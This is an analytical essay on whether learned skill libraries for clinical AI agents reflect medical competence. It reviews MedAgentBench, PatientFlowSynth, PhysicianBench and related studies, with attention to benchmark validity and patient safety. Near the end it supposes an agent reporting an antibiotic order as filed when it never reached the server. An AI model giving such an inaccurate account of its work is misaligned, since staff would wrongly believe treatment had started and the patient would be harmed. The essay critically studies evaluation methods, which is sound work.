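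Two precautions would keep failed calls from hiding an agent's medical knowledge. The agent should get a short manual for the new interface and an error message after a bad call, so it can try again. A clinician should also judge the action the agent intended, separately from whether the server accepted it, so that ordering the right drug with the wrong field name is not counted as the same mistake as ordering the wrong drug.

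A gain under the third condition would point to something other than medicine or the interface, such as a habit of reading instructions carefully. To rule out an effect of prompt length alone, the researchers would also need a control library of the same length, and the DBBench skills would suffice.

The experiment would need more training runs than these studies usually have. The transfer results typically have a standard deviation of 7 points between runs. With that much variation, the experiment would need about eight runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, and about 30 to have the same chance of detecting a 5-point difference.

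*From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026) describes a similar exchange outside medicine, in which the model GLM-5.2 learned skills in two programming harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, and the researchers then swapped them. Across six benchmarks, skills from the other harness still helped, but less than skills learned in the same harness. This suggests that learned skills are usually only partly tied to the interface. General policies for approaching a task seem to transfer better than instructions for a particular tool.

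In medicine, the exchange between the two versions of MedAgentBench comes close to the first condition. The second condition matters most for claims about medical learning, and FHIR-AgentBench is a poor substitute for it because its questions are different too. Yang and colleagues claim that skills without names and numbers are reusable, but they worked with a single server, so their claim also needs this kind of test.

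### Two task types the agents never practised

Moll and colleagues also tested whether skills carry over to new tasks on the same server. They kept MedAgentBench's task types 6 and 7 out of training, then ran the trained agents on all 60 tasks of those types.

| Model | No skills | GRASP | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.7% | 56.3% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.1% | 52.3% | 20.0% |
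| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 18.1% | 41.7% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3% | 27.2% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4, low reasoning effort | 1.7% | 80.6% | 16.7% |

GPT-5.4 went from solving about one of the 60 tasks to about 48, even though the agent had never practised either type of task. This looks like the study's strongest evidence of broad learning, but that interpretation depends on why such a capable model failed nearly all the tasks at first.

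Type 6 tasks require an average, which in Jiang and colleagues' example is a patient's average blood glucose over the last 24 hours. The prompt supplies the current time and the code "GLU", and the agent needs to fetch the readings, discard the older ones, average the rest and return a number. Type 7 is probably the simpler request for the patient's most recent glucose reading, and neither type involves a decision about treatment.

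These tasks are not too hard for language models. GPT-4.1 solved more than half of them in Chen and colleagues' redesigned set-up. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, also seems to have solved many of them with the original prompt. It failed only 22 of the 150 tasks that just require reading the record, so if types 6 and 7 both belong to that group, it solved at least 38 of their 60 tasks.

Without skills, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, did best, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 scored almost nothing. The stronger models probably broke some requirement of the set-up repeatedly, since we would expect them to do better than Flash Lite if the obstacle were medical knowledge or arithmetic.

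The problem may have been one that the published skills address. GPT-5.4's patient-lookup skill includes a warning against sending several requests at once, and another skill specifies the form of the final call. A model that got either wrong could fail every glucose task, and a skill learned on other tasks would correct the mistake. Paging is another possibility, because nurses measure glucose often and the first page of results may not include the latest readings. Moll and colleagues don't report the cause, but the transcripts of the failed attempts should show it.

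The v2 results support the idea that the library mainly removed an operational obstacle. The held-out task types there, follow-up scans for cancer and stopping drugs that prolong the QT interval, involve more medicine than averaging glucose. Without skills, the five models already solved 75–85% of these tasks. GRASP raised gpt-oss-120b from 75.2% to 86.0% and Gemini from 76.3% to 80.0%, but the other three models did worse with it, including DeepSeek, which fell from 83.6% to 67.0%. If the libraries had given the models medical knowledge that applied to new problems, we would expect a more consistent gain, since the models still had 15–25 points of room to improve.

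Two task types are also a very small sample of new tasks. A library scores 50% if it completely fixes one and does nothing for the other, so small differences between libraries can change the result a lot. GRASP's held-out scores on the original benchmark had standard deviations of 15 to 21 points for four of the five models.

### Libraries written by another model

Moll and colleagues gave each model's MedAgentBench library to other models to test whether a library works only because it corrects the habits of the model that wrote it. Each cell of the table shows the score on practised task types before the slash and the score on types 6 and 7 after it.

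| Library written by | Used by gpt-oss-120b | Used by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Used by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No library | 40.6% / 8.7% | 54.2% / 18.1% | 45.1% / 1.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.8% / 56.3% | 79.7% / 36.1% | 72.4% / 51.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 65.6% / 57.8% | 71.4% / 41.7% | 69.3% / 58.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.0% / 77.8% | 76.6% / 71.1% | 85.4% / 80.6% |

Each model did better with another model's library than with no library. On the held-out types, GPT-5.4's library helped the other two models more than their own did, by 21.5 points for gpt-oss-120b and 29.4 for Gemini. Moll and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can state facts about the environment that a weaker one can follow but could not put into words itself.

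The advantage was smaller on the practised types. There, gpt-oss-120b scored 12.8 points lower with GPT-5.4's library than with its own, and Gemini did best with gpt-oss-120b's library. GPT-5.4 did worse with either borrowed library than with its own. When other models used Gemini's library, their held-out scores had standard deviations above 30 points, so those scores are weak evidence.

Moll and colleagues conclude from the results of transfer between models and between benchmarks that the skills describe the environment, and are neither habits of one model nor general clinical competence. Transfer between models is evidence that the skills aren't one model's habits, but it can't rule out clinical competence, because a good medical rule would also transfer easily between models. The evidence against clinical learning has to come from the results of transfer between benchmarks and from the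 content of the skills.

### Gains outside medicine

GRASP also works where there is no medicine to learn. Moll and colleagues ran it with gpt-oss-120b on four other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | No skills | GRASP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household chores in a text game | 23.3% | 51.7% | 28.4 points |
| WebShop | Finding products in an online shop | 20.7% | 41.3% | 20.6 points |
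| DBBench | Database queries | 65.6% | 70.6% | 5.0 points |
| OS Interaction | Working in an operating system | 48.6% | 49.5% | 0.9 points |

The test sets are small. ALFWorld has 20 test tasks, so its gain is about six tasks, and the gain on OS Interaction is less than one task out of 35. Still, the gains on ALFWorld and the shopping tasks are too large to dismiss.

Moll and colleagues think GRASP helps most where tasks recur in a predictable form and a program can check the result. An operating system offers many ways to do most things, and a lesson from one task may never apply again. MedAgentBench is closer to the text game in this respect. The gain there is larger than any of these four, but its size alone is no reason to think the agent learned medicine.

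### The case for generalization in MedAgentBench v2

Chen and colleagues are more optimistic, concluding that their redesigned agent's reasoning and decision-making "generalized well to new clinical scenarios". The agent solved 88.67% of the 300 new v2 tasks, close to its 91% on the original ones. Nobody adjusted it to the new tasks, so the result is good evidence that the redesign was not just tailored to the old ones.

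This run is weaker evidence that learned lessons carry over, because Chen and colleagues do not specify whether the agent had its memory notes. Much of the performance also comes from the underlying model. In Moll and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1 without skills solved 70.5% of the v2 test tasks and 84.9% of the held-out tasks, or roughly 73% overall, weighted by the number of task types. Chen and colleagues' tools and prompt may account for most of the remaining 15 or so points.

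The new tasks also use the same interface, and the prompt still gives the medical instructions. The score therefore shows that the agent can usually carry out an unfamiliar protocol, but not whether it would know what to do without one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions in both versions are often more explicit than real ones, because doctors tend to write tersely and expect others to fill in the gaps.

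Their most interesting evidence is that once the agent had a memory note about missing HbA1c results, it also stopped ordering unnecessary follow-up tests in the potassium task. This is hard to explain as a medical lesson, because a missing HbA1c result implies nothing about when to repeat a potassium test. The note is also an instruction to order a test in more cases, so simply copying that behaviour would have made the over-ordering in the potassium task worse.

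The note more plausibly helped the model read the instructions correctly. Both instructions contain a condition followed by an order, and the note may have led the model to check more carefully what each condition covers. The system prompt already contained a general rule for such sentences, so the note may have prompted the model to apply it where it previously had not. The change may also have been accidental, because almost any addition to a prompt can change a borderline decision.

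Researchers could distinguish these explanations with a small experiment that runs the potassium task many times with each of three notes: the HbA1c note; a note of the same length about a conditional instruction outside medicine, such as one for booking a meeting room; and an unrelated note with no condition. If the first two notes helped equally and the third did not, the agent would have learned to read conditions. If all three helped, the wording of the note would hardly matter. The results would suggest that medical content played a part only if the HbA1c note helped more than the meeting-room note.

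## Clinical competence and the tests that reach it

Reading conditions carefully is useful on a ward, but a student needs other abilities to pass medical school. Many medical educators describe these abilities using four levels, which the American educator George Miller set out in *The Assessment of Clinical Skills/Competence/Performance* (1990). The table applies these levels to atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes.

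| Level | Typical test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knows | Written questions about facts | List the factors that raise the risk of a stroke |
| Knows how | Written cases | Decide from a description whether a patient needs a blood thinner |
| Shows how | A simulated patient or ward | Take the history, check the chart, prescribe and arrange follow-up |
| Does | Observation of real work | Treat such patients safely in daily practice |

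Recent language models sometimes approach or exceed human performance on parts of the standard medical exam benchmarks, as Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Experience Makes Skillful*. Some systems also do well in simulations, at least at diagnosis. In *Building Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI (October 2026) reported on a study, published that month in *Science*, that compared its system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both had to ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

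Current models clearly know a lot of medicine, then, so the open question is what a gain on a FHIR benchmark measures.

MedAgentBench seems to belong at "shows how", because the agent works in a simulated record system instead of describing what it would do. No benchmark in a simulated record system reaches "does". Miller's levels describe how examiners test someone, though, not how much medicine the test contains, and an agent on MedAgentBench mostly shows how to carry out an order that someone else has decided on. With a student, examiners can usually infer the lower levels from the higher ones, since a student who treats a simulated patient well must know the facts behind the treatment. They can't do this with an agent whose prompt contains the treatment rule, as in the potassium task.

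### When reading the record is part of medicine

Some knowledge of the record is also clinical knowledge. Suppose a nurse asks an agent whether a patient in pain has had morphine. The chart contains a 2 p.m. order for it but no MedicationAdministration, the FHIR resource that records a given dose. If the agent mistakes the order for a dose, the nurse could withhold pain relief. The opposite error, overlooking a dose that was recorded, could lead the nurse to give another too soon.

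Whatever software a hospital uses, and even if it keeps paper charts, it has to distinguish a medication order from a dose that was given. It also has to distinguish a laboratory result entered by mistake, which FHIR marks "entered-in-error", from a negative result. A doctor who read the mistaken entry as negative would be wrong about the patient.

Other facts about the record are only conventions. FHIR represents a visit as an Encounter resource and gives it the status "finished" when it is over. The status "completed" is valid for a vaccination but not for a visit. Clinicians don't need to know this to practise medicine, but an agent that searches for "completed" visits may find none and conclude that the chart has no evidence about what happened during the patient's visits.

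### What one sentence about FHIR changed

*PatientFlowSynth*, which researchers at Oracle Health published in November 2026, measures the effect of telling an agent about this convention. In each task, the agent checks a claim against a patient's chart, for example that the patient received a particular vaccine at the latest completed follow-up visit. The agent can search the chart but not change it. It must label the claim as supported, refuted, lacking sufficient evidence or subject to conflicting evidence, and cite the records that justify the label.

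The researchers' software makes matched versions of each chart that differ only in the evidence. For the vaccine claim, one version has a completed vaccination, another has a vaccination with the status "not-done", a third has no record that counts either way, and a fourth has both a completed and a not-done record. The question stays the same across versions, so an agent can't do well by always giving the most likely answer. There are 18,000 tasks, built from 225 synthetic patients and 18 question templates.

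The main score, strict success, requires the correct label and citations that exactly match an accepted set of records the agent retrieved during the attempt. Where the answer depends on a complete search, one of the server's replies must also show that the agent searched everything it needed to.

In the main experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did 3,600 tasks twice, once with each version of the instruction. Both versions asked about a "completed" visit, but one added that FHIR records such a visit as "finished". With that addition, strict success rose from 40.7% to 51.3% (a gain of 10.6 points, 95% confidence interval 8.4 to 12.8), and the share of attempts with sufficient citations rose from 68.2% to 93.8%.

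However, on the 900 tasks where the correct label was "insufficient evidence", the share of correct labels fell from 49.2% to 29.3%. A true statement about FHIR seems to have made the agent worse at recognizing when the evidence was insufficient.

The search records suggest a different explanation. Without the added sentence, the agent failed to find the visit in 239 of these 900 tasks. It then saw no evidence and nearly always answered that there was not enough, which was correct by accident. Subtracting the published counts shows that it got 235 of those 239 labels right, or 98%. When it did find the visit, it had to interpret the records there, and it got only 208 of 661 labels right, or 31%. Its overall score combined the two:

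0.734 × 31.5% + 0.266 × 98.3% = 49.2%.

With the added sentence, the agent found the visit every time, so the accidental successes disappeared. Its accuracy was then 29.3%, close to its earlier accuracy on tasks where it had found the visit.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 48 new patients, running each task twice with Luna and with another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Both models showed the same pattern. The table shows the percentage of correct labels on tasks with insufficient evidence.

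| Model and patients | Visit found without the sentence | Correct when found | Correct when not found | Correct with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, 225 patients | 661 of 900 | 31% | 98% | 29% |
| Luna, 48 new patients | 266 of 384 | 39% | 93% | 42% |
| Terra, 48 new patients | 186 of 384 | 51% | 95% | 47% |

These comparisons do not prove that finding the visit caused the errors, because the charts where an agent finds the visit unaided may differ from the rest. But on the 661 tasks where Luna found the visit in both conditions, its accuracy was only 1.4 points lower with the added sentence, a difference within the range of chance. The sentence probably did little to change Luna's judgment and mainly revealed that it was already weak.

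In the replication, strict success rose by 11.1 points for Luna and by 44.5 points for Terra, which went from 35.9% to 80.4%. Three other models showed no clear gain. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 64.1% to 65.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 18.2% to 14.6%, but both changes could be due to chance. Qwen3.8-27B already found the visit in 99.5% of attempts without the sentence, so adding it could do little to help.

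The added sentence, a true statement about finished visits, works like a very short skill, so the result also matters for skill learning. A gate like GRASP's that scored only the labels might reject the sentence because it removes so many accidental passes. A gate based on strict success would be less likely to reject it. Strict success rose from 18.6% to 24.6% even on the tasks with insufficient evidence, because an agent must find the visit before it can cite it.

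An incomplete skill can also do harm. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave the models short notes about other status fields. One note correctly explained which statuses make a laboratory result usable but did not mention that the result must also contain a value, so a doctor who followed it would accept an empty result as evidence. In 32 tasks with insufficient evidence, Luna wrongly labelled 15 claims as supported when given this note, compared with 3 when given an irrelevant note of the same length.

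### How much of the judgment is medical

The benchmark's definitions partly determine whether a chart contains too little evidence to judge a claim, although making that decision looks like clinical competence. In *PatientFlowSynth*, a laboratory record with the status "final" but no value neither supports nor refutes a claim, while a cancelled record refutes it. *PatientFlowSynth* describes these rules as evaluation policies rather than universal clinical definitions.

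One test of how much the rules mattered used edited charts from 74 real, de-identified patients. When the models received the search and citation requirements but not the rules for status fields, Luna correctly labelled one of 148 attempts with insufficient evidence, and Terra labelled none correctly. With the full rules, both labelled all 148 correctly, so they could evidently apply the distinction once the rules stated it.

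Clinicians needed less help than the models. Two clinicians each labelled 24 selected cases from the synthetic charts, using definitions of the four labels and some examples but not the detailed rules. Both agreed with the benchmark on all nine cases labelled as having insufficient evidence, which suggests that clinicians recognize what the label describes. The comparison with the models is loose, because the cases differed and the clinicians did not have to search for the records. In an earlier review, an emergency physician agreed with 19 of 20 labels but raised concerns about 11 cases, including all five with insufficient evidence. Often the concern was that the display did not make clear whether something had not happened or had not been recorded.

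Strict success also counts some good work as failure. When the researchers accepted searches that were equivalent to the expected ones, 1,301 failures became successes across the main study and the replication. This change raised the measured benefit of the sentence about finished visits from 10.6 to 17.7 points for Luna in the main study.

The charts limit what the results can show about hospitals. Synthea, a program that simulates patient histories, generated the records of the 225 patients, and the standard validator checked that they were valid FHIR, not that they were medically plausible. The 18,000 tasks are variations on 18 templates and three rules about status fields, so they cover far fewer than 18,000 independent clinical situations. The grader also does not automatically count a free-text note as equivalent to a structured laboratory result, although clinicians often rely on notes.

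Each of the four evidence states also makes up a quarter of the main study's tasks. A hospital's mix would be different, and the mix affects whether the added sentence helps. If we assume that an answer was right whenever its label for a missing claim was right, the sentence raised accuracy by about 22 points on the other tasks and lowered it by about 20 on those with insufficient evidence. It would therefore reduce overall accuracy if a little more than half of questions lacked sufficient evidence. A hospital would also care about the type of error, since falsely reporting that a patient has had a vaccine is usually worse than asking someone to check.

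### Tasks from real consultations

*PhysicianBench*, published in May 2026, tests much more of what a doctor does. Its 100 tasks come from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor sends a specialist a question and the specialist reviews the chart and recommends tests or treatment. The tasks cover 21 specialties and take an average of 27 tool calls, and a panel of 11 physicians reviewed them. An agent has to find the relevant history, interpret it, place orders and write up its assessment. The charts include clinical notes, which MedAgentBench leaves out.

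The benchmark divides the tasks into 670 checkpoints. A checkpoint might test whether the agent noticed that two estimates of kidney function disagree, or whether it chose a sensible strategy for preventing strokes in low-risk atrial fibrillation. Programs check the orders on the server and can accept a statin prescription with any dose in the right range. For calculated scores, a program computes the right value from the chart and compares it with the value in the agent's text. A language model grades the reasoning and the written notes against a rubric.

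GPT-5.5 did best of the 12 models, completing 46.3% of the tasks, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 31.7%. GPT-5.5 solved 28% of the tasks on all three attempts. All the models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so these figures probably understate what the newest models can do.

Three of these models also have MedAgentBench scores, from the Cura 1T experiments of Chen, Qi and colleagues:

| Model | MedAgentBench | PhysicianBench |
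|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4% | 46.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 84.7% | 17.0% |

On MedAgentBench, the three models score within seven points of each other, with Gemini slightly ahead. On PhysicianBench, GPT-5.5 solves nearly eight times as many tasks as Gemini. Three models are too few to estimate a correlation, and Gemini may have been a poor fit for PhysicianBench's harness. Still, a hospital that used MedAgentBench to choose a model for consultations would have picked the one with the lowest PhysicianBench score.

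The scoring rule accounts for part of the low scores. An agent succeeds at a task only if it passes every checkpoint, and tasks have an average of 6.7 checkpoints. If checkpoints were equally difficult and independent, a model that passed 89% of them would complete about 46% of the tasks, while one that passed 66% would complete about 6%. Real checkpoints vary in difficulty and depend on one another, but the example shows how an agent can get most of a consultation right and still fail the task.

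### Where the consultations go wrong

The researchers sorted the failed checkpoints by type. Averaged over the 12 models, 50.4% involved clinical reasoning, 18.8% placing orders, 18.4% documentation and 12.4% finding data. They conclude that clinical interpretation, rather than tool use or data access, is the main bottleneck. The shares depend on how many checkpoints of each type the benchmark contains, so they do not prove that a reasoning step is harder than an order. But they show that an agent could operate the record system perfectly and still fail many of the tasks.

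The researchers looked more closely at the "clinical reasoning" failures of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the models usually had the right general idea but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. They rarely reached a wrong conclusion, such as a wrong diagnosis. An omission can still matter a great deal to a patient, for example one who starts a drug without the blood tests that would detect its side effects. An omission can also count as a failure because of what the rubric happens to list, since two good specialists may not include the same details in a plan.

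The most common failure in placing orders was that the agent wrote the correct action in its note but never created the order. The mistake is operational, since the medical decision is right, but in a hospital the patient would go without a scan that the note recommended. An agent could probably learn to avoid this mistake from a skill such as "create every order that the note recommends", which would benefit patients without adding to the agent's medical knowledge.

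Thoroughness also explains much of GPT-5.5's lead over Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 averaged 42 tool calls per task, compared with Claude's 25, and covered more of the required items. Claude sometimes contradicted the chart, in one case saying that a patient took no drug to reduce stomach acid when the chart listed pantoprazole, which is one. The researchers attribute the lead to GPT-5.5 applying similar clinical reasoning more consistently, not to greater medical knowledge. Thoroughness is still part of clinical competence, since a doctor who knows the right treatment but misses a drug in the chart may prescribe something dangerous.

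MAI-DxO's success in diagnosis does not guarantee success in the work that follows it. The best model other than GPT-5.5 completed 43.6% of the diagnosis tasks but only 23.5% of those that required planning a treatment.

### Skills for tasks with medical content

Skill learning can also be applied beyond interfaces. In *MedSkill-E²*, Hua, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied it to tasks that require medical or scientific methods, such as calculating a clinical score, deciding whether a study belongs in a review, and judging laboratory evidence about a gene variant. None of the tasks involves placing patient orders in a record system.

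The researchers start from the problem that agents often ignore the skills they have. Across nine models and two harnesses, agents solved 19.4% of the tasks without a skill, 38.4% when a suitable skill was available, and 82.3% when the prompt also told them to read and apply it. The problem is less common than these figures suggest, because the researchers selected tasks that an agent failed on its own and solved when told to use the skill.

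To close the gap, a language model compares an agent's attempts at the same task with and without the extra instruction, then adds whatever helped to the skill. On 87 new tasks, the rewritten skills raised GLM-5.2 from 36 correct answers to 84 and GPT-5.5 from 58 to all 87. But the new tasks belong to the same four groups as the practice tasks, and two of those groups, with 27 test tasks each, consist of variants of a single original problem.

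These skills are very different from a warning about patient ids. In the rewritten skill for reviews that accept only randomized trials, the rule is to judge a study by how it actually assigned patients to treatments. A study that assigns patients alternately to two treatments is not randomized, because the staff can predict which treatment the next patient will get. In another skill, for statistical analysis of genes, the rule is to include everything the experiment could have measured, even items that no database has annotated. Both rules would hold in any software, though they concern research methods rather than the treatment of patients.

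These rules were already in the original skills or their reference files, and the rewriting made agents more likely to find and apply them. A skill has a short description that the agent always sees and a longer body that it has to open. When Hua and colleagues changed only the description in one experiment, the agent opened the skill in 100% of attempts instead of 62%, and its accuracy rose from 52.9% to 96.6%. Much of the improvement came from consulting its instructions more often, which is useful for any kind of work.

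Tasks with medical content can also depend on conventions. One asks for the delta gap, a number that doctors use to detect overlapping disturbances in the blood's acidity. The patient has a sodium of 130, a chloride of 96 and a bicarbonate of 12. The anion gap is therefore 130 − (96 + 12) = 22, and the skill defines the delta gap as the anion gap minus 12, which gives 10. The agent read this rule but used a formula from memory that also subtracts the fall in bicarbonate from its normal value of 24:

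(22 − 12) − (24 − 12) = −2.

The grader marked −2 as wrong. Doctors use both definitions, so the agent failed to follow its instructions but did not make a medical error. The mistake could still mislead a colleague in a hospital that had agreed on the first formula.

Testing did not reliably keep false statements out of these skills either. One rewritten skill for gene variants used "greater than" for a threshold in all cases, although the source uses "greater than" for evidence that a variant is harmful and "less than" for evidence that it is harmless. The skill passed all 13 validation tasks, but on the test tasks the number of correct answers fell from 27 to 22. The agent's failure to read the reference files also contributed to the drop. The review step had caught the error in another version of the same skill but missed it in this one. The false rule, like the wrong drug codes in GRASP's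 naloxone skill, survived because the skill could pass the available tests despite the error.

### Skills for diagnosis and treatment

SkeMex, a system by Sun and colleagues, comes closer to learning clinical work. It writes skills based on an agent's attempts at medical tasks and keeps three kinds: general reasoning strategies, knowledge for a category such as differential diagnosis or treatment planning, and instructions for using tools. Before adding a skill, the system checks that it states when it applies and contains concrete clinical steps. Each skill has a usefulness score, which rises or falls with the results of the attempts that use it. The system retrieves the most promising skills for each case and eventually removes those that do not help.

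The benchmarks include interviews with simulated patients, written cases, exam questions and medical images. Most are scored by whether the final answer is correct, but for two, a language model grades free-text answers against clinical criteria. SkeMex raised DeepSeek-V3.2's average score from 48.2% to 56.1% on new cases from the benchmarks it had learned from, and from 62.0% to 75.8% on five other benchmarks.

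That second gain depends heavily on AgentClinic, where an agent questions a simulated patient and requests examinations. SkeMex doubled the score on the text-only version, from 34.1% to 68.2%. But Reflexion, a much simpler method that reuses notes on past attempts, reached 60.3%, and another memory method reached 66.4%. Since both methods produced most of the same gain, the agent without memory was probably making a basic mistake, such as answering too early. On the other four benchmarks, SkeMex gained 8.7 points on average, which is a better estimate of how well its skills carry over.

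The researchers also removed each kind of skill in turn. On five benchmarks, the full system averaged 53.2%, compared with 48.7% without the skills for particular medical categories, 47.3% without those for using tools and 45.1% without the general strategies. Tool skills therefore mattered about as much as the medical category skills, even on tests of diagnosis and treatment. The skills also made agents take more steps, with the average on one image benchmark rising from 1.5 to 4.6, so some of the gain may come from the extra steps.

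| Method | What the skills contain | What a task's score depends on |
|---|---|---|
| GRASP on MedAgentBench | Order of requests, patient ids, answer formats | Exact answers and orders |
| MedSkill-E² | Methods for assessing trials, gene variants and statistics, with reminders to consult them | Exact final answers |
| SkeMex | Reasoning strategies, steps for types of clinical case, use of tools | Correct answers or a clinical rubric |

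The methods differ in many ways, so the table cannot isolate the effect of the tasks. It does suggest that skill learning picks up whatever the score depends on. If so, GRASP lacks medical content mainly because it practised on MedAgentBench, where the instructions already supply the medical knowledge.

Running GRASP on PhysicianBench would test this. A skill for checking kidney function before prescribing adds nothing to the score on the potassium task, but it could satisfy a checkpoint in a consultation whose rubric includes that check. The gate would have to count checkpoints instead of completed tasks, because a single improvement would rarely turn a failure into a pass for an agent that fails most tasks. The gain might be much smaller than on MedAgentBench, because PhysicianBench's 100 different consultations have little of the repetition that GRASP relies on.

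## What a benchmark gain implies for patient safety

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to let an agent with a learned skill library place orders. Its safety committee has seen that such a library raised a model's score on MedAgentBench from 40.6% to 88.8%, and it wants to know whether patients would be safer. To get from the score to that conclusion, the committee has to accept five premises:

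1. The agent's score rose.
2. The rise reflects an ability, not quirks of the test.
3. The ability is clinical.
4. The agent keeps the ability when it works on live records.
5. Using the agent lowers harm to patients.

Moll and colleagues defend only the first two. They say their benchmarks measure "procedural reliability", not clinical correctness or patient outcomes. Readers can easily assume the other three without noticing, because the tasks involve patients and drugs.

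### Construct validity

Whether a score reflects the ability that people read into it is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for qualities that nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence or depression. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, argue that medical benchmarks need the same scrutiny. They describe three kinds of evidence:

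- Criterion validity: the score predicts an outcome outside the test, such as how accurately a model diagnoses real patients.
- Content validity: the tasks are representative of the work.
- Construct validity in the narrow sense: differences in score come from differences in the quality itself, so rankings should agree with those from other tests of the same quality.

Modern theorists treat all three as evidence for construct validity in the broad sense. They also hold that validation supports a particular interpretation of a score, not the test itself. MedAgentBench can therefore be a valid test of operating a FHIR server without being a valid test of medical judgment.

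Alaa and colleagues tried such a validation on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams. They matched each question to ten doctors' notes from a large academic hospital in which the same drug or diagnosis appeared in the plan for the patient. They then calculated

α = P(correct on the real case | correct on the exam question).

If the exam predicted practice perfectly, α would be 100%. GPT-4 answered 71% of the exam questions correctly but only 28% of the real cases. Its α was 29%, so knowing that it had answered a question correctly barely helped predict how it would do on the matching patients. Llama 3 scored lower on the exam (54%) but higher on the real cases (48%). Across all seven models in the results, the correlation between the two accuracies is close to zero.

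Seven models is a small sample, and all of them are old. GPT-4 also often gave no answer on the real notes, and Alaa and colleagues concede that matching cases by drug or diagnosis may not be the best measure of similarity. MedQA is further from hospital work than MedAgentBench, so its failure does not prove that MedAgentBench predicts badly, but it does show that how well MedAgentBench predicts needs to be checked. A hospital could match each MedAgentBench task type to real requests from its wards and see how often an agent that passes the benchmark task also completes the real ones. Alaa and colleagues suggest that hospitals run such checks themselves and publish only the scores, so that no patient data has to leave the hospital.

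Few language model benchmarks are carefully validated. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 of them and found that only about half of the papers discussed validity. Few used statistical tests, and nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area.

### From a higher score to a clinical ability

gpt-oss-120b's score rose by an average of 48.2 points over five training runs, about 15 times the standard error. However, all five runs used the same 64 test tasks, so they show that GRASP reliably produces a good library, but not how much the result would change with a different set of tasks.

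The grader's quirks surely explain some of the rise, but some of the learned skills, such as the patient lookup, would help on any server with the same interface. The committee can accept that the agent gained an ability, as long as it describes that ability narrowly.

It is also reasonable to call the ability clinical, because reading a chart correctly is part of medicine. A doctor has to find a patient's latest potassium level before treating it, for example, and *PatientFlowSynth* showed how much an agent's conclusions can depend on knowing how FHIR labels a finished visit. Still, in the tasks behind the published skills, the prompt supplied the treatment rules. The committee could fairly call the result operational skill with some clinical use, but it has no evidence that the agent's medical judgment improved.

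### Live record systems

Moll and colleagues list several ways a hospital might differ from their benchmarks. Its records can be incomplete or contradict each other, much of the information is in free text, and staff use local codes and several connected systems. Some decisions depend on things that no record contains. The lower scores on FHIR-AgentBench with imported libraries suggest that even a change of interface can eliminate the benefit.

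*EHR-MCP* (Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) gives a more direct view of agents on real records. In the study, GPT-4.1 used custom tools to search a Japanese hospital's record database. The model consistently chose the right tool and was nearly perfect on simple retrieval, but it had trouble with complex tasks. Most errors came from calling a tool with the wrong arguments or misreading its output.

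Skills learned on MedAgentBench are meant to prevent these errors, which supports the idea that operational skill is useful in a hospital. But the agent only retrieved information, using tools built for that hospital's database, so the study provides no evidence about placing orders or about skills learned elsewhere.

Some US hospitals already use language models on live records. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026), from Duke Health, describes a platform that searches and summarizes records for staff. It also cites a randomized trial of Scout, a platform with the same purpose, and a report on Stanford's ChatEHR. Wide adoption would show that staff find such a tool useful, not that it is safe. Searching and summarizing records is a more limited task than placing orders, but it can still cause harm. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026)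 points out that agents may influence clinical decisions without placing any orders. A summary that omits a penicillin allergy can lead a doctor to prescribe the wrong antibiotic.

Kameron Black, the physician who worked on both versions of MedAgentBench, says in Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025) that newer models have improved a surprising amount. Black considers real-world pilots feasible if researchers design them carefully, but also says that before anyone uses these agents, "we need to know how often and what type of errors are made". A well-run pilot is a good way to find out whether an ability carries over to live records, so researchers don't have to know that it does before running one.

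Evidence from clinical AI more broadly is a reason for caution about benchmark gains. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), strong model performance has not consistently led to clinical impact, and nearly half of clinical AI studies still use simulated scenarios instead of real patient data.

### The case for operational reliability

A defender of these benchmarks can argue that the ability they measure matters for safety whether or not it is clinical, because purely operational errors injure people. If an agent orders the right drug at the right dose in the wrong chart, one patient may receive a drug meant for another, who goes without treatment. If it orders heparin for a patient who already has an active heparin order, the patient may get twice the intended dose and bleed. If an antibiotic order never reaches the server but the agent reports it as filed, a patient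 with sepsis may go untreated for hours while the staff believe treatment has started.

Better medical knowledge would not prevent any of these errors. A brilliant diagnostician who files orders in the wrong charts is dangerous, and a hospital could not safely use an agent that fails most of its tasks, regardless of its medical knowledge. Safety therefore requires operational reliability. On this view, a method that more than doubles an agent's success rate removes a real obstacle to safe use, whether or not the skills it improves count as medical.

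This argument is sound and is the best reason for a hospital to care about the gain. The gain's value depends on how well the benchmarks test for these errors.

| Error | What the benchmarks check | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Order for the wrong patient | Whether the order refers to the expected patient | Most mix-ups between real patients with similar names or numbers |
| Duplicate order | Whether the agent handles existing orders as expected in a few v2 tasks | Whether the older order really stops |
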